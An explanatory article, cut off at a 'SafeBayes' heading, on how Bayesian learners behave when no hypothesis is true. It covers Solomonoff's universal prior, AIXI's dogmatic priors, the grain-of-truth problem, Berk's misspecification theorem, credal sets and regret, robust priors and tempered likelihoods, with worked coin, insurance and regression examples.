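# Learning when no hypothesis is true: infra-Bayesian, robust and regret-based alternatives to universal priors

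## What does a Bayesian learner assume, and what does a universal prior add?

In Bayesian learning, a learner (a person, a statistical procedure or a computer program) makes predictions and decisions by weighting rival hypotheses about the world according to how well each has predicted the data so far. Observations arrive one at a time. Before each one, the learner must assign probabilities to the possible outcomes or choose an action whose reward depends on the outcome. Each hypothesis is a complete probability model, which means it gives the probability of every possible next observation after any history of observations (and of actions, if the learner acts). The hypothesis class is the set of hypotheses the learner can consider.

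Most theorems about Bayesian learners assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is one of the hypotheses in the class. Under misspecification, every full hypothesis in the class is false and the standard guarantees no longer apply. We should expect misspecification when a learner runs on a computer much smaller than the world around it. One response, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff in the 1960s, is to enlarge the class to include every computable world. Other approaches weaken or drop the realizability assumption. Robust Bayesian statistics modifies the Bayesian method to tolerate somewhat wrong models. Regret analysis compares the learner with a fixed set of rivals without assuming that any of them is true. Imprecise probability replaces the single distribution with a set of distributions. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, builds on imprecise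 probability and lets a learner use hypotheses that describe only part of the world.

### The mixture and its guarantee

Suppose a learner watches a coin and considers two hypotheses, that the coin is fair and that it lands heads with probability 0.9. The prior is the weight the learner gives each hypothesis before seeing any data, say one half each. The learner predicts by averaging the two hypotheses' probabilities using these weights, and this average is the mixture. Three heads in a row have probability 0.125 if the coin is fair and 0.729 if it is biased, so their probability under the mixture is 0.427. After seeing them, the learner multiplies each prior weight by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The new weights are the posterior, here about 0.15 for the fair coin and 0.85 for the biased one, and the learner now gives a fourth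 head a probability of about 0.84.

In symbols, let w(ν) be the prior weight of hypothesis ν and ν(x) the probability that ν gives to a sequence of observations x. The mixture is

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x), summed over the class.

The usual way to score a forecaster is log loss: minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what then happened, in units called nats. Probabilities of successive observations multiply, so their logarithms add, and the learner's total loss on x is −ln ξ(x). A forecaster who knew the true hypothesis μ would lose −ln μ(x). Under realizability μ is one of the terms in the sum, and no term is negative, so

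ξ(x) ≥ w(μ) μ(x), and therefore ln μ(x) − ln ξ(x) ≤ ln(1/w(μ)).

The left side of the last inequality is the learner's excess log loss. The right side does not depend on the length of x, so the same bound holds however long the sequence gets. It also holds on average over the sequences that μ produces. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* states this averaged bound using relative entropy, the expected excess log loss of one distribution when another is true. The relative entropy between μ and the mixture is at most ln(1/w(μ)), and it is a sum of one non-negative term per time step. Because the sum stays finite over infinitely many steps, the terms must shrink to zero, so the learner's predictions converge to the true probabilities.

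If a Bayesian learner gives the true hypothesis a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, its total log loss over the whole future exceeds that of the true hypothesis by at most 100 × ln 2, or 69.3 nats. A forecaster would lose the same amount by assigning 50% probability to each of a hundred outcomes that were certain.

The excess log loss stays under the bound on every sequence. The summed gap between the learner's next-step probabilities and the true ones, measured along the sequence that actually occurs, is below ln(1/w(μ)) only in expectation, so it can be larger on some sequences. A crude argument gives a bound that fails with probability at most δ by multiplying the expected bound by 1/δ, which in the example comes to 6,930 nats for 99 per cent confidence. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) proves a sharper high-probability bound. It also constructs a class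 of two hypotheses in which, with probability at least δ, the summed gap exceeds a quantity that grows with the square of ln(1/δ), so some loosening of the bound is unavoidable at high confidence.

The inequality ξ(x) ≥ w(ν) ν(x) follows from algebra alone, so it holds for every ν in the class, whether or not ν is true. Realizability is needed for the step from "little worse than μ" to "close to the real probabilities", because that step requires μ, a member of the class, to be the source of the data. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* states this condition explicitly, saying that the Bayesian considers a class "large enough to contain μ". If the class has no true member, the inequality still limits how much worse the learner can do than each hypothesis in it, but those hypotheses may themselves predict badly.

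### Solomonoff's universal prior

How large is large enough? Solomonoff's proposal was to admit every hypothesis that a computer program can express and to give shorter programs more weight. Fix a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and call it the reference machine. Let K(ν) be the length in bits of the shortest program for ν on that machine. The universal prior gives ν the weight

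w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)).

A second construction feeds the reference machine fair coin flips in place of a program and computes the probability that the output begins with x. The flips produce a particular 100-bit program with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so short programs dominate here too. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the two constructions are equivalent but not always equal. Both have to allow "semimeasures", whose probabilities may sum to less than one, because some programs run forever without printing anything more.

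Every computable probability distribution now has positive weight, so every computable world is realizable. The general bound becomes K(μ) ln 2, which is the 69.3 nats of the earlier example when the world's shortest program is 100 bits long. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives Solomonoff's own version, in which, for any computable μ, the expected squared difference between the universal prediction and the true probability, summed over all time, is below K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant. The predictor converges especially fast on an endless run of ones, because a very short program prints it. A world that takes a million bits to describe is equally realizable, but the bound then allows about 693,000 nats of excess loss, so the theorem may be of no use to a learner with a short life.

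So the modeller no longer has to guess the right class. The one remaining assumption is that the world is computable.

### What the universal prior costs

No computer can run the universal predictor. A program can print increasing lower bounds that converge to the universal probability of a sequence, but no one can tell at any stage how far the current bound is from that probability. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), also by Leike and Hutter, proves by a diagonal argument that nothing better is possible. Suppose some program computed the universal predictor. A slightly longer program could then run it on the bits so far and print whichever next bit has the lower predicted probability. The resulting sequence is computable, so by Solomonoff's bound the predictor must eventually predict it almost perfectly. But the predictor never gives the bit that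 is printed a probability above one half, so its log loss is at least 0.693 nats at every step. This contradiction shows that no program can compute the universal predictor.

The construction also works against every computable substitute. For any program P that predicts bits, however many hypotheses it mixes, the sequence that always contradicts P is computable, and its shortest program is longer than P's by at most a small constant. P never learns this sequence, so it cannot learn a world that contains a copy of P and a few lines of code that act against its forecasts. Running time creates a similar problem. A learner that works with many hypotheses has to evaluate them all, which takes more computation than any one of them does. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy concluded from this that the agent is too big to fit into its own hypothesis space. She described Bayesian agents as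 having a "dogmatic belief" that the world has low computational complexity, since all their hypotheses do.

Another drawback is that the prior depends on the choice of reference machine. This dependence is tolerable for pure prediction. Any universal machine can run another's programs with a translator, so switching machines changes K, and with it the error bound, by at most the length of the translator (the invariance theorem). But this constant can be arbitrarily large. Leike and Hutter point out that on a machine whose shortest program is longer than m bits, there is no guarantee of fewer than m errors.

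For agents that act, the choice can be ruinous. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, is the agent that holds a universal prior over all computable environments and always takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. Leike and Hutter proved that no invariance theorem holds for it. Their main construction, the "dogmatic prior", starts from an arbitrary computable policy π and an ordinary universal mixture ξ, with rewards between 0 and 1. They define an environment ν that behaves just like ξ as long as the agent follows π, and that pays zero reward forever after the first departure from π. Then they form a new mixture,

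ξ′ = ½ ν + (ε/2) ξ.

ξ′ is still a universal mixture because it gives every computable environment positive weight. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so their relative weights stay at 1/(1+ε) and ε/(1+ε). If the agent departs from π, it can expect at most ε/(1+ε), which is less than ε. As long as it expects more than ε from following π, it keeps doing so and never discovers that departing would not be punished.

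Suppose the task is to predict bits for a reward of 1 per correct answer, and π gets every third bit right. AIXI with this prior keeps earning an average of one third per bit, while random guessing would earn one half. The result is disturbing because the tampering can be so small. The translator that runs the ordinary machine's programs on the rigged machine is only −log₂ ε bits long, rounded up, which is 10 bits for ε = 1/1000. Ten extra bits add only about 7 nats to a lifetime's loss bound in a prediction task, but here they determine what the agent does for the rest of its life. Leike and Hutter also built an "indifference prior" for agents with a finite lifetime of m steps. Under this prior, the first m observations are independent of the agent's actions, so every policy is optimal.

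AIXI learns to predict the consequences of the policy it follows, but it may never try other policies. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), researchers had conjectured that AIXI would come to act optimally in every computable environment, but the bad priors are counterexamples, and extra exploration can restore convergence. One way to add exploration is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random from its posterior, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then draws again. Exploration can be dangerous, though, when mistakes are irreversible. Leike and Hutter observe that BayesExp, an exploring variant of the Bayesian agent, has to take actions that by its own estimate are very likely to be extremely damaging.

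### Worlds that contain the learner's equals

Games naturally produce worlds like the artificial one in the diagonal argument, which was built to make the predictor fail. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Their result assumes that each player's prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives positive weight to the strategies the others actually use. But the other players are Bayesians too, so their strategies are best responses to their own beliefs. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a reasonably large class of strategies that also contains the best responses of players whose beliefs range over that class.

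A small class of strategies can contain a Bayesian's best response to its beliefs over that class. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) give the example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which every strategy in the class cooperates until some set time, or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. A Bayesian who believes that the opponent plays one of these strategies will play one of them too. If the class also contains tit-for-tat, which repeats the opponent's last move, the best response falls outside the class. They remark that a Bayesian agent usually needs to be more powerful than its environment.

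John Nachbar's theorems of 1997 and 2005 made the difficulty general. They apply to repeated games in which no action is always at least as good as the others and in which it pays to know the opponent's move in advance. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, restate the result as a conflict between four conditions on a class of strategies:

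- Each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- The class is closed under simple changes such as renaming the actions.
- For every randomising strategy, the class contains a deterministic one that only ever takes actions to which the randomising strategy gives more than some fixed probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best response within the class.

No class meets all four. Matching pennies illustrates the conflict. One player wins if two coins show the same face, and the other wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic and each learns to predict the other, whoever is losing could obviously do better by showing the other face, but fails to do so.

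Leike and colleagues avoided this problem by using a reflective oracle. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary black box that answers questions for a program. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does program T, on input x, output 1 with probability greater than p?", where T may itself consult the oracle. This could create a paradox, because T could query the oracle about which output T is more likely to produce and then output the opposite. To prevent this, the oracle may answer at random when the true probability is exactly p. If it answers T's query with a fair coin flip, T outputs 0 and 1 equally often, so the probability is exactly 1/2 and the random answer is consistent. If a program might never halt, the oracle assigns the probability of not halting to one of the outputs.

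Suppose the hypothesis class is all environments that a randomising program with access to this oracle can compute. The Bayesian mixture over the class is itself in the class. The optimal policies are too, because an agent can choose between two actions by asking the oracle which has the higher expected reward, and the oracle's random answer settles ties. The class therefore includes worlds that contain other Bayesian agents of equal power. Nachbar's theorem does not apply because the third condition fails. Wyeth and colleagues construct a strategy that at step t does the opposite of what the oracle reports about the t-th program on the list, and no deterministic strategy in the class is consistent with it at every step.

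A Bayesian learner with a bad prior can do badly even when the true environment is in its hypothesis class. In Leike and colleagues' version of matching pennies, the players do not know what game they are in and hold dogmatic priors, so one repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the other always plays heads. They earn about 2/3 and 1/3 per round, respectively. Players who use Thompson sampling do converge to approximate equilibrium, even in unknown games. Kalai and Lehrer's original question was about Bayesian players in a known repeated game. Wyeth and colleagues supply a solution for that case, which they report Leike and colleagues' 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved.

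Wyeth and colleagues call the problem solved, but Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, say that it remains open "despite some recent progress using reflective oracles". They probably disagree about what counts as a natural class. No reflective oracle is computable. Some are limit-computable, meaning that a program can print guesses that converge to the oracle's answers, though nobody can tell at any point how close the guesses are. All the players must also share the same oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues concede that this critical assumption is hard to justify, except perhaps for an agent predicting itself or for members of a common culture. The construction proves that self-containing classes can exist, but it does not give a learner on real hardware a class that contains its rivals.

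This gap appears repeatedly in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their users intend. Kosoy argued on AXRP that any proof, in some mathematical model, that a system will behave well has to deal with worlds the system cannot fully describe. An AI is a physical part of the world it models, and it cannot hold a perfect model of itself, but it has to reason about its own future behaviour if it plans to improve itself. Kosoy and Pathak add the case of several AIs acting for different groups of users, where some run similar source code or can predict one another. In such settings, a theorem that assumes the true environment is in the class relies on a premise that the designer has reason to think false. Better learning theory may not be enough for alignment, and Kosoy and Pathak call their own work a small step.

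### Credal sets, maximin and regret

Several alternatives to realizability represent a state of belief as a credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that any weighted average of two members is also a member, and "closed" means that the set includes its boundary. For a coin, a credal set is an interval. A learner might hold that the probability of heads lies between 0.3 and 0.45, without judging which values in that range are more likely. A Bayesian prior over the same interval would average out to a single probability of heads.

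The worst-case expectation of a quantity is its lowest expected value over the distributions in the credal set. With the interval just given, a ticket that pays 1 on heads has a worst-case expectation of 0.3, and a ticket that pays 1 on tails has one of 0.55. A maximin learner chooses the action with the highest worst-case expectation. If it can choose either ticket or a sure payment of 0.5, it takes the tails ticket. If the sure payment is 0.6, it takes the payment, although the tails ticket's expected value could be as high as 0.7.

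Regret is the total reward by which a learner falls short of a stated benchmark. If the benchmark is 0.55 per round and the learner collects 530 over 1,000 rounds, its regret is 20. Theorists look for regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, because the average shortfall per round then goes to zero. For instance, regret equal to √T is about 32 after 1,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, so the average shortfall drops from about 0.032 per round to 0.001.

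Regret is measured against a benchmark, which differs between frameworks. The excess log loss of the Bayesian mixture is regret against a forecaster who knows the truth. Without realizability, the benchmark may be the best member of a comparison class, a fixed set of predictors or policies that need not include a true one. Kosoy and Pathak use the reward that an agent could guarantee itself if it knew which credal set of outcomes belongs to each action, but not which distribution an adversary will pick from the set. They note that this is an easier target than the best hypothesis in hindsight, so the same regret figure can mean quite different performance in different frameworks.

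## What happens to Bayesian learning when every hypothesis is false?

A Bayesian learner's posterior weights always sum to one, so even when every hypothesis is false the weight has to go somewhere. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out where. Under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses nearest the truth, where "nearest" means having the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence. This is another name for relative entropy, the expected excess log loss per observation. If q is the true distribution of an observation and p is a hypothesis about it, the divergence is

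D(q‖p) = Σ q(y) ln(q(y)/p(y)), summed over the possible outcomes y.

It is zero if p equals q and positive otherwise. If the coin is fair and the hypothesis gives heads a probability of 0.6, it is about 0.020 nats.

The theorem rests on the law of large numbers. Suppose the observations are independent draws from q. Each observation y multiplies the posterior odds of p against a rival p′ by p(y)/p′(y), so it adds the logarithm of that ratio to the log odds. Over many observations, the average addition approaches D(q‖p′) − D(q‖p). If p is nearer to the truth by 0.01 nats, 1,000 observations typically multiply its odds by about e¹⁰, or 22,000. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, prove an exponential version of the theorem for continuous families of hypotheses. In their example, a coin is fair but the learner considers only heads-probabilities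 of 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and the posterior converges to 0.6.

Later work relaxed Berk's restrictive conditions. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, covered models with infinitely many parameters, and Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating*, covered observations that depend on one another. But some regularity in the world is still necessary. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, considers a learner who believes that a coin has some fixed bias, with all biases equally likely. If the coin in fact alternates between heads and tails, the learner's forecast settles at one half, which misses the pattern but is the best a fixed bias allows. If the coin instead gives 1 head, then 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on, the share of heads swings between about one third and two thirds forever.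 The forecast follows that share, so the learner gives a probability of nearly two thirds to one face just as a long run of the other begins.

### Two wrong coins

Berk also showed that if several hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior need not converge. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only heads-probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 and gives each a prior weight of one half. Both have a divergence of 0.059 nats from the truth. A head is twice as likely under 2/3 as under 1/3, so each head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each tail halves them. When heads outnumber tails by s, the odds are 2ˢ to 1. A surplus of 10 heads, which is not unusual in a few hundred tosses, gives odds of 1,024 to 1.

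The surplus follows a random walk with no drift. Its typical size after n tosses is about √n, so after 10,000 tosses it might be 100, and the odds would then be about 10³⁰ to 1. The walk also returns to zero infinitely often and reaches large values on both sides, so the learner keeps switching forever between being nearly certain of one false hypothesis and being nearly certain of the other. A different prior only shifts the starting point of the walk.

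The learner is usually close to one of the extremes. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) calculates how often this happens when the two hypotheses are that a coin lands heads with probability 0.4 or 0.6, but the coin is actually fair. The posterior lies between 0.01 and 0.99 in 27 per cent of datasets after 1,000 tosses, and in 0.9 per cent after a million. More data makes the learner more confident, although the data contain no evidence for either hypothesis over the other. Yang and Zhu suspect that something similar happens in biology, where Bayesian methods routinely give evolutionary trees posterior probabilities near 100 per cent. Biologists sometimes get conflicting but very strongly supported trees when they analyse the same data under different models of evolution.

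Before the first toss, the learner with two wrong coins has a perfect forecast, because its mixture gives heads a probability of exactly one half. Shalizi made the same point with bell curves in a blog post, *Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises* (2009). He conceded that a sensible statistician would compare the fitted model with the data and reject it. If 5,050 of 10,000 tosses land heads, the discrepancy is obvious, because the favoured hypothesis predicts about 6,667. But this check is not part of Bayesian updating, which only compares the hypotheses with one another.

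Exact ties are rare, but near-ties can also mislead. Autzen (2018), in *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox*, notes that Bayesian inference looks much more benign if one false model is strictly nearer the truth, because the posterior eventually concentrates on that model. This can take thousands of observations. Yang and Zhu replaced the 0.4 coin with a 0.42 coin, which is slightly less wrong than the 0.6 coin. After 1,000 tosses, the 0.6 coin still had a posterior above 0.99 in 14.8 per cent of datasets, and the chance of this error stays above 1 per cent until about 11,600 tosses. In their words, the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". They found the effect only when the two hypotheses err in opposite directions. If the choice is between 0.4 and 0.42, which err in the same direction, 0.42 dominates.

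### Betting against the learner

A bettor who knows that the coin is fair can make money from the learner, who believes the probability of heads is either 1/3 or 2/3. Before each toss, the bettor offers a ticket for 0.6 that pays 1 if the face in the lead comes up. Once a face leads by three or more, the learner gives it a probability of at least 0.63 and buys the ticket. The ticket is worth 0.5, so the learner loses an average of 0.1 on each one. Over 10,000 tosses, the lead is below three only about 400 times on average, so the bettor can expect to gain about 960. The learner never stops buying for good, because its only alternative hypothesis is the opposite bias.

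Gelb's thought experiment of the "Dutch-booking Bayesians" gives the bettor more power. A Dutch book is a series of bets that each look fair to the person who accepts them but together guarantee a loss. Omega, a very good predictor, has two yes-no questions whose answers are independent, each yes with probability one half. Omega picks one question and asks it to Bob, a Bayesian, who may answer or decline to bet. A correct answer wins 1.1 and a wrong answer loses 1.

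Bob assumes that his answer does not influence the truth. Whatever single distribution he holds over the true answers and Omega's choice, once he hears the question either "yes" or "no" must have a probability of at least one half. He therefore values the bet at 0.05 or more and accepts. But Omega has predicted what he would say to each question. Bob would be right on both with probability 1/4, and in every other case Omega asks one that he will get wrong. His expected payoff is

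1/4 × 1.1 − 3/4 × 1 = −0.475.

Bob can still win a single round, so his loss becomes practically certain only over many rounds. Experience does not help him, because if he notices that "no" is right three times out of four and switches to "no", Omega starts picking questions whose answer is "yes". To avoid losing, Bob would have to give up the causal assumption and consider the strange hypothesis that giving an answer makes it wrong.

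Gelb contrasts Bob with Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian whose belief is a credal set containing every distribution Bob might have held. For any pair of answers Ingrid might plan, the set includes a distribution in which Omega asks a question she will get wrong, if there is one. Betting therefore has a negative expected value in the worst case, while refusing is worth zero, so she refuses. This result depends on Omega foreseeing her answers. If she could answer by tossing a coin Omega cannot predict, she would be right half the time under every distribution in the set, and betting would be worth 0.05.

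### The nearest hypothesis can lead to the wrong act

A learner can lose money without any opponent. Suppose each round has three possible outcomes with true probabilities (0.50, 0.49, 0.01), and the third outcome costs the learner 1,000. Insurance against this loss costs 5 a round and is worth 10. The learner considers two hypotheses:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 (loss of 1,000) | Divergence from the truth | Value of insurance |
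|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0 | 10 |
| A | 0.50 | 0.499 | 0.001 | 0.014 | 1 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.229 | 10 |

A is much nearer to the truth, so the posterior concentrates on A. Over a typical 100 rounds, the log odds move 21.5 nats towards A, which multiplies A's odds by about two billion. The learner then values the insurance at about 1 and declines it, losing 5 per round on average compared with someone who buys it.

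B has the probability of the disaster exactly right. When the disaster happens, the odds shift by a factor of ten towards B, but this adds only 2.3 nats in B's favour in 100 rounds. B's errors about the two harmless outcomes subtract far more. These errors do not matter for the insurance decision, but they determine which hypothesis the posterior favours. The divergence does not depend on the loss of 1,000, so raising the loss to a million would make A's error a thousand times more expensive and leave the posterior unchanged.

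A learner can choose the wrong action even when his hypothesis predicts everything he sees. Esponda and Pouzo analyse an overconfident worker whose average output is (ability + effort) × θ, where θ is an unknown rate of return. Suppose ability and θ are both 1 and effort a costs a²/2, so the best effort is 1. The worker is convinced that his ability is 2 and tries to learn θ from his output. Disappointing results lead him to underestimate θ, so he works less. He settles at an effort of 0.618 and an estimated θ of 0.618. At that effort his model predicts an average output of 2.618 × 0.618 = 1.618, which is exactly what he produces, so he never sees a reason to work harder.

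The worker's choices determine his data, which is true of most learners that act. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, classify what can happen when a learner uses Thompson sampling with two false hypotheses and two actions. Suppose the rewards are noisy and average 1 for action 1 and 2 for action 2. Under the first hypothesis the averages are 1 and 0, and under the second they are 0 and 2. Each hypothesis is right only about the action it predicts is better. A learner that happens to take action 1 several times therefore sees evidence for the first hypothesis and takes action 1 more often. The posterior eventually concentrates on one of the two hypotheses, but which one depends on chance. If the learner settles on action 1, it averages 1 a round forever when it could have averaged 2. The paper calls this regime self-confirming.

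In their self-defeating regime, acting on either hypothesis produces evidence for the other, so the posterior never settles. Esponda and Pouzo's example of a monopolist shows the same kind of cycle, although he always takes the action that looks best instead of using Thompson sampling. He can charge 2, which sells 34 units on average, or 10, which sells 2. He believes that sales fall linearly with price, but the true line is not among those he considers. After a long spell at the low price, his best-fitting line predicts 10 sales at the high price, which would bring in 100 instead of 68, so he raises the price. He then earns only 20, and every line that fits those sales implies revenue of more than 50 at the low price, so he lowers it again.

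Dai and colleagues show that regret grows linearly with the number of rounds in the self-defeating regime, and also in the self-confirming regime when the learner settles on the wrong action. If the posterior concentrates on a false hypothesis that happens to favour the best action, regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

### What survives

The log-loss bound still holds when every hypothesis is false, because it doesn't depend on where the data come from. On every sequence, even one chosen by an adversary who knows the learner's algorithm, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in the class by at most ln(1/w), where w is that hypothesis's prior weight. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, point out that the bound covers the hypothesis that turns out best in hindsight. For the learner with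 two wrong coins, this means a total log loss at most 0.693 nats above the better coin's, despite the endless switching. But over 10,000 tosses, even the better coin's loss is typically more than 500 nats higher than that of someone who always gives heads a probability of one half, and the learner's loss is about as high.

To see why log loss allows such a guarantee, imagine an investor who divides her money among several fund managers and never moves it again. If she gave half to the manager who turns out to be best, she ends up with at least half of what she would have had by giving that manager everything, because that half alone grows to this amount. The mixture divides probability among hypotheses in the same way. If the best hypothesis starts with probability one half, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that hypothesis's by at most ln 2, however long the data sequence is.

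Actions do not divide up like this. When B's posterior weight has fallen to one in two billion, the learner declines the insurance entirely rather than buying a small fraction of it, and bears the whole loss when the disaster comes. Over 10,000 rounds, its log loss is about 2,150 nats lower than B's on average, so it more than satisfies the bound. Yet someone who acted on B would end up 50,000 richer on average. A learner can predict well by log loss and still make bad decisions, because log loss does not measure what is at stake in each outcome.

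Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* bounds the total loss of a Bayesian decision-maker, for general loss functions, in terms of the loss of someone who knows the true distribution. But Hutter assumes that the true distribution belongs to the hypothesis class, which is false here. Regret bounds for other losses can hold without this assumption if the learner weights the predictors it is compared with by the losses they actually incur.

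Even for log loss, the guarantee covers only hypotheses with positive prior weight, and a prior can give positive weight to at most countably many. Ryabko (2016), in *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors*, reports that for some larger classes, a predictor exists that achieves zero regret in average log loss, while every Bayesian mixture over the class falls short by a large constant. He advises modellers to choose a class large enough to contain the true process, even if this increases the worst-case error, but a learner much smaller than its world cannot do this.

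## Can robust Bayesian methods repair the posterior?

Statisticians use the name "robust Bayes" for two programmes. One checks how much the conclusions change if the prior weights are slightly wrong. The other weakens the effect of each observation, or replaces the likelihood (the probability that a hypothesis assigns to the data) with something else, so that small errors in the hypotheses affect the conclusions less.

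### Robust priors

Berger, in *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*, describes the field as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. The input in doubt is usually the prior. A modeller who has written down a prior π₀ rarely trusts its exact numbers, so she replaces it with a contamination class, which contains every prior of the form

π = (1 − ε) π₀ + ε q.

Here ε is the share of the prior that she doubts, and q is any distribution from a set she chooses. *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors* (Berger and Berliner, 1986) studies the range of posterior probabilities an event can have as π varies over the class. If the range is narrow, the doubt about the prior hardly matters. *Ranges of Posterior Measures for Priors with Unimodal Contaminations* (Sivaganesan and Berger, 1989) works out the ranges when q must have a single peak,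 which excludes some of the stranger priors.

A learner that has to act can use the Γ-minimax rule, which picks the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss over the priors in a class Γ. A tutorial chapter in *Robust Bayesian Analysis* places this rule between two older ones. It reduces to ordinary Bayesian decision-making if Γ contains one prior, and to the minimax rule, which uses no prior information, if Γ contains every distribution. *Estimation Under Ambiguity*, by Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig, applies a version that takes the worst case after seeing the data to economic models in which the data can only partly determine the parameters. The prior's influence never fades in such models, so robustness to the choice of prior remains useful however much data arrives.

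It helps much less for the learner with two wrong coins, who thinks that a fair coin lands heads with probability 1/3 or 2/3. Suppose π₀ gives each hypothesis a weight of one half, ε is 0.1, and q can be any distribution over the two. The prior weight on the 2/3 hypothesis then lies between 0.45 and 0.55. If heads outnumber tails by 10, the odds in favour of that hypothesis are multiplied by 1,024, so the posterior odds lie between about 838 and 1,252. Under every prior in the class, the learner is more than 99.8 per cent sure of the same false hypothesis.

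The learner also loses money under Γ-minimax. If a bettor offers a ticket for 0.6 that pays 1 on heads, its lowest value under any prior in the class is 0.666, so the learner buys it, although it is worth only 0.5. Berger and Berliner also proposed selecting the prior in the class under which the observed data were most probable. Here that prior puts all the contamination on the leading coin, which raises the odds to 1,252.

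The range is so narrow because q only moves weight between hypotheses that the learner already had. Suppose q can also put weight on a fair coin, and the learner has seen 205 heads and 195 tails. If all the contamination goes to the fair coin, the posterior of the 2/3 coin is about one in 120 million. If it all goes to the 2/3 coin, that coin's posterior is still above 0.999. A Γ-minimax learner values the ticket at about 0.5 and refuses it. But the modeller had to think of the fair coin first, and if she had added it to an ordinary prior, the learner would have learned that the coin was fair.

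### Tempering the likelihood

The simplest change to the likelihood is to raise it to a power η between 0 and 1, called the learning rate. The result is the tempered posterior,

π_η(θ | x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ π(θ) × [p_θ(x₁) × … × p_θ(xₙ)]^η,

where θ labels the hypotheses, p_θ(x) is the probability that hypothesis θ gives to x, and ∝ means "equal after rescaling to sum to one". Setting η = 1 gives ordinary Bayes, and with η = 0 the learner keeps its prior forever. At η = 0.1, ten observations move the odds as far as one did before.

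For the two wrong coins, η = 0.1 turns odds of 1,024 to 1 into 2 to 1. This only postpones the overconfidence, because the typical surplus grows like the square root of the number of tosses. After a hundred times as many tosses, the tempered learner is as overconfident as the ordinary one was.

A fixed η also doesn't change the posterior's limit. When the tempered posterior converges, it converges to the hypothesis nearest the truth in relative entropy, as in Berk's theorem for ordinary Bayes. In the insurance example, hypothesis A understated the chance of a disaster but gained 21.5 nats on its rival every 100 rounds. With η = 0.1, A takes 1,000 rounds to gain that much, and the learner still ends up declining insurance it should buy.

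The reason to temper is that, in a large hypothesis class, an ordinary posterior may fail to concentrate on even the nearest hypothesis, or take far too long to do so.

### A regression that goes wrong

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, demonstrated this failure with simulated data. The learner had to predict a number Y from up to 50 other numbers, called covariates, or up to 100 in a second version. Y was 0.1 times the sum of the first four covariates, plus random noise. The learner averaged over linear models, where model p uses the first p covariates, and its prior favoured small p. All the models assume that the noise has the same variance for every data point.

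In the control experiment this assumption was true. In the other experiment, Grünwald and van Ommen tossed a fair coin for each data point, and if it landed on one particular side, they set Y and all the covariates to exactly zero. They doubled the noise variance of the remaining points from 1/40 to 1/20, so the average noise variance was the same in both experiments.

The zero points lie exactly on the true regression line, and the best four-covariate model is still the nearest to the truth and still has the lowest expected squared error. Standard Bayes did very well in the control experiment, but with the zero points it put its weight on models with far too many covariates and fitted the noise. Its squared error was about three times that of the best model until around 100 observations. It eventually recovered, but much later with 100 covariates than with 50. This suggests that it would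 never recover with infinitely many covariates, though Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) concede in the journal version that finite simulations cannot prove this.

This happens because a mixture of hypotheses can behave unlike any of its members. Each hypothesis in the class has equal noise everywhere. But regression lines with different slopes can all pass through the same point at zero and diverge away from it, so a mixture of them gives a narrower forecast at zero than elsewhere. The data also vary less at zero than elsewhere, so the mixture gets a lower log loss than the best single hypothesis, even though most of the lines in it are bad.

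Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. If the model and prior were correct, the probability that the mixture beats a hypothesis drawn from the prior by K nats or more would be at most e^(−K). In their simulation, the mixture's lead after about 90 observations was so large that this probability was below e^(−30), or about one in ten trillion. This does no harm if the only goal is low log loss, but it does when the posterior is used for squared-error prediction or to find out which covariates matter.

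### SafeBayes

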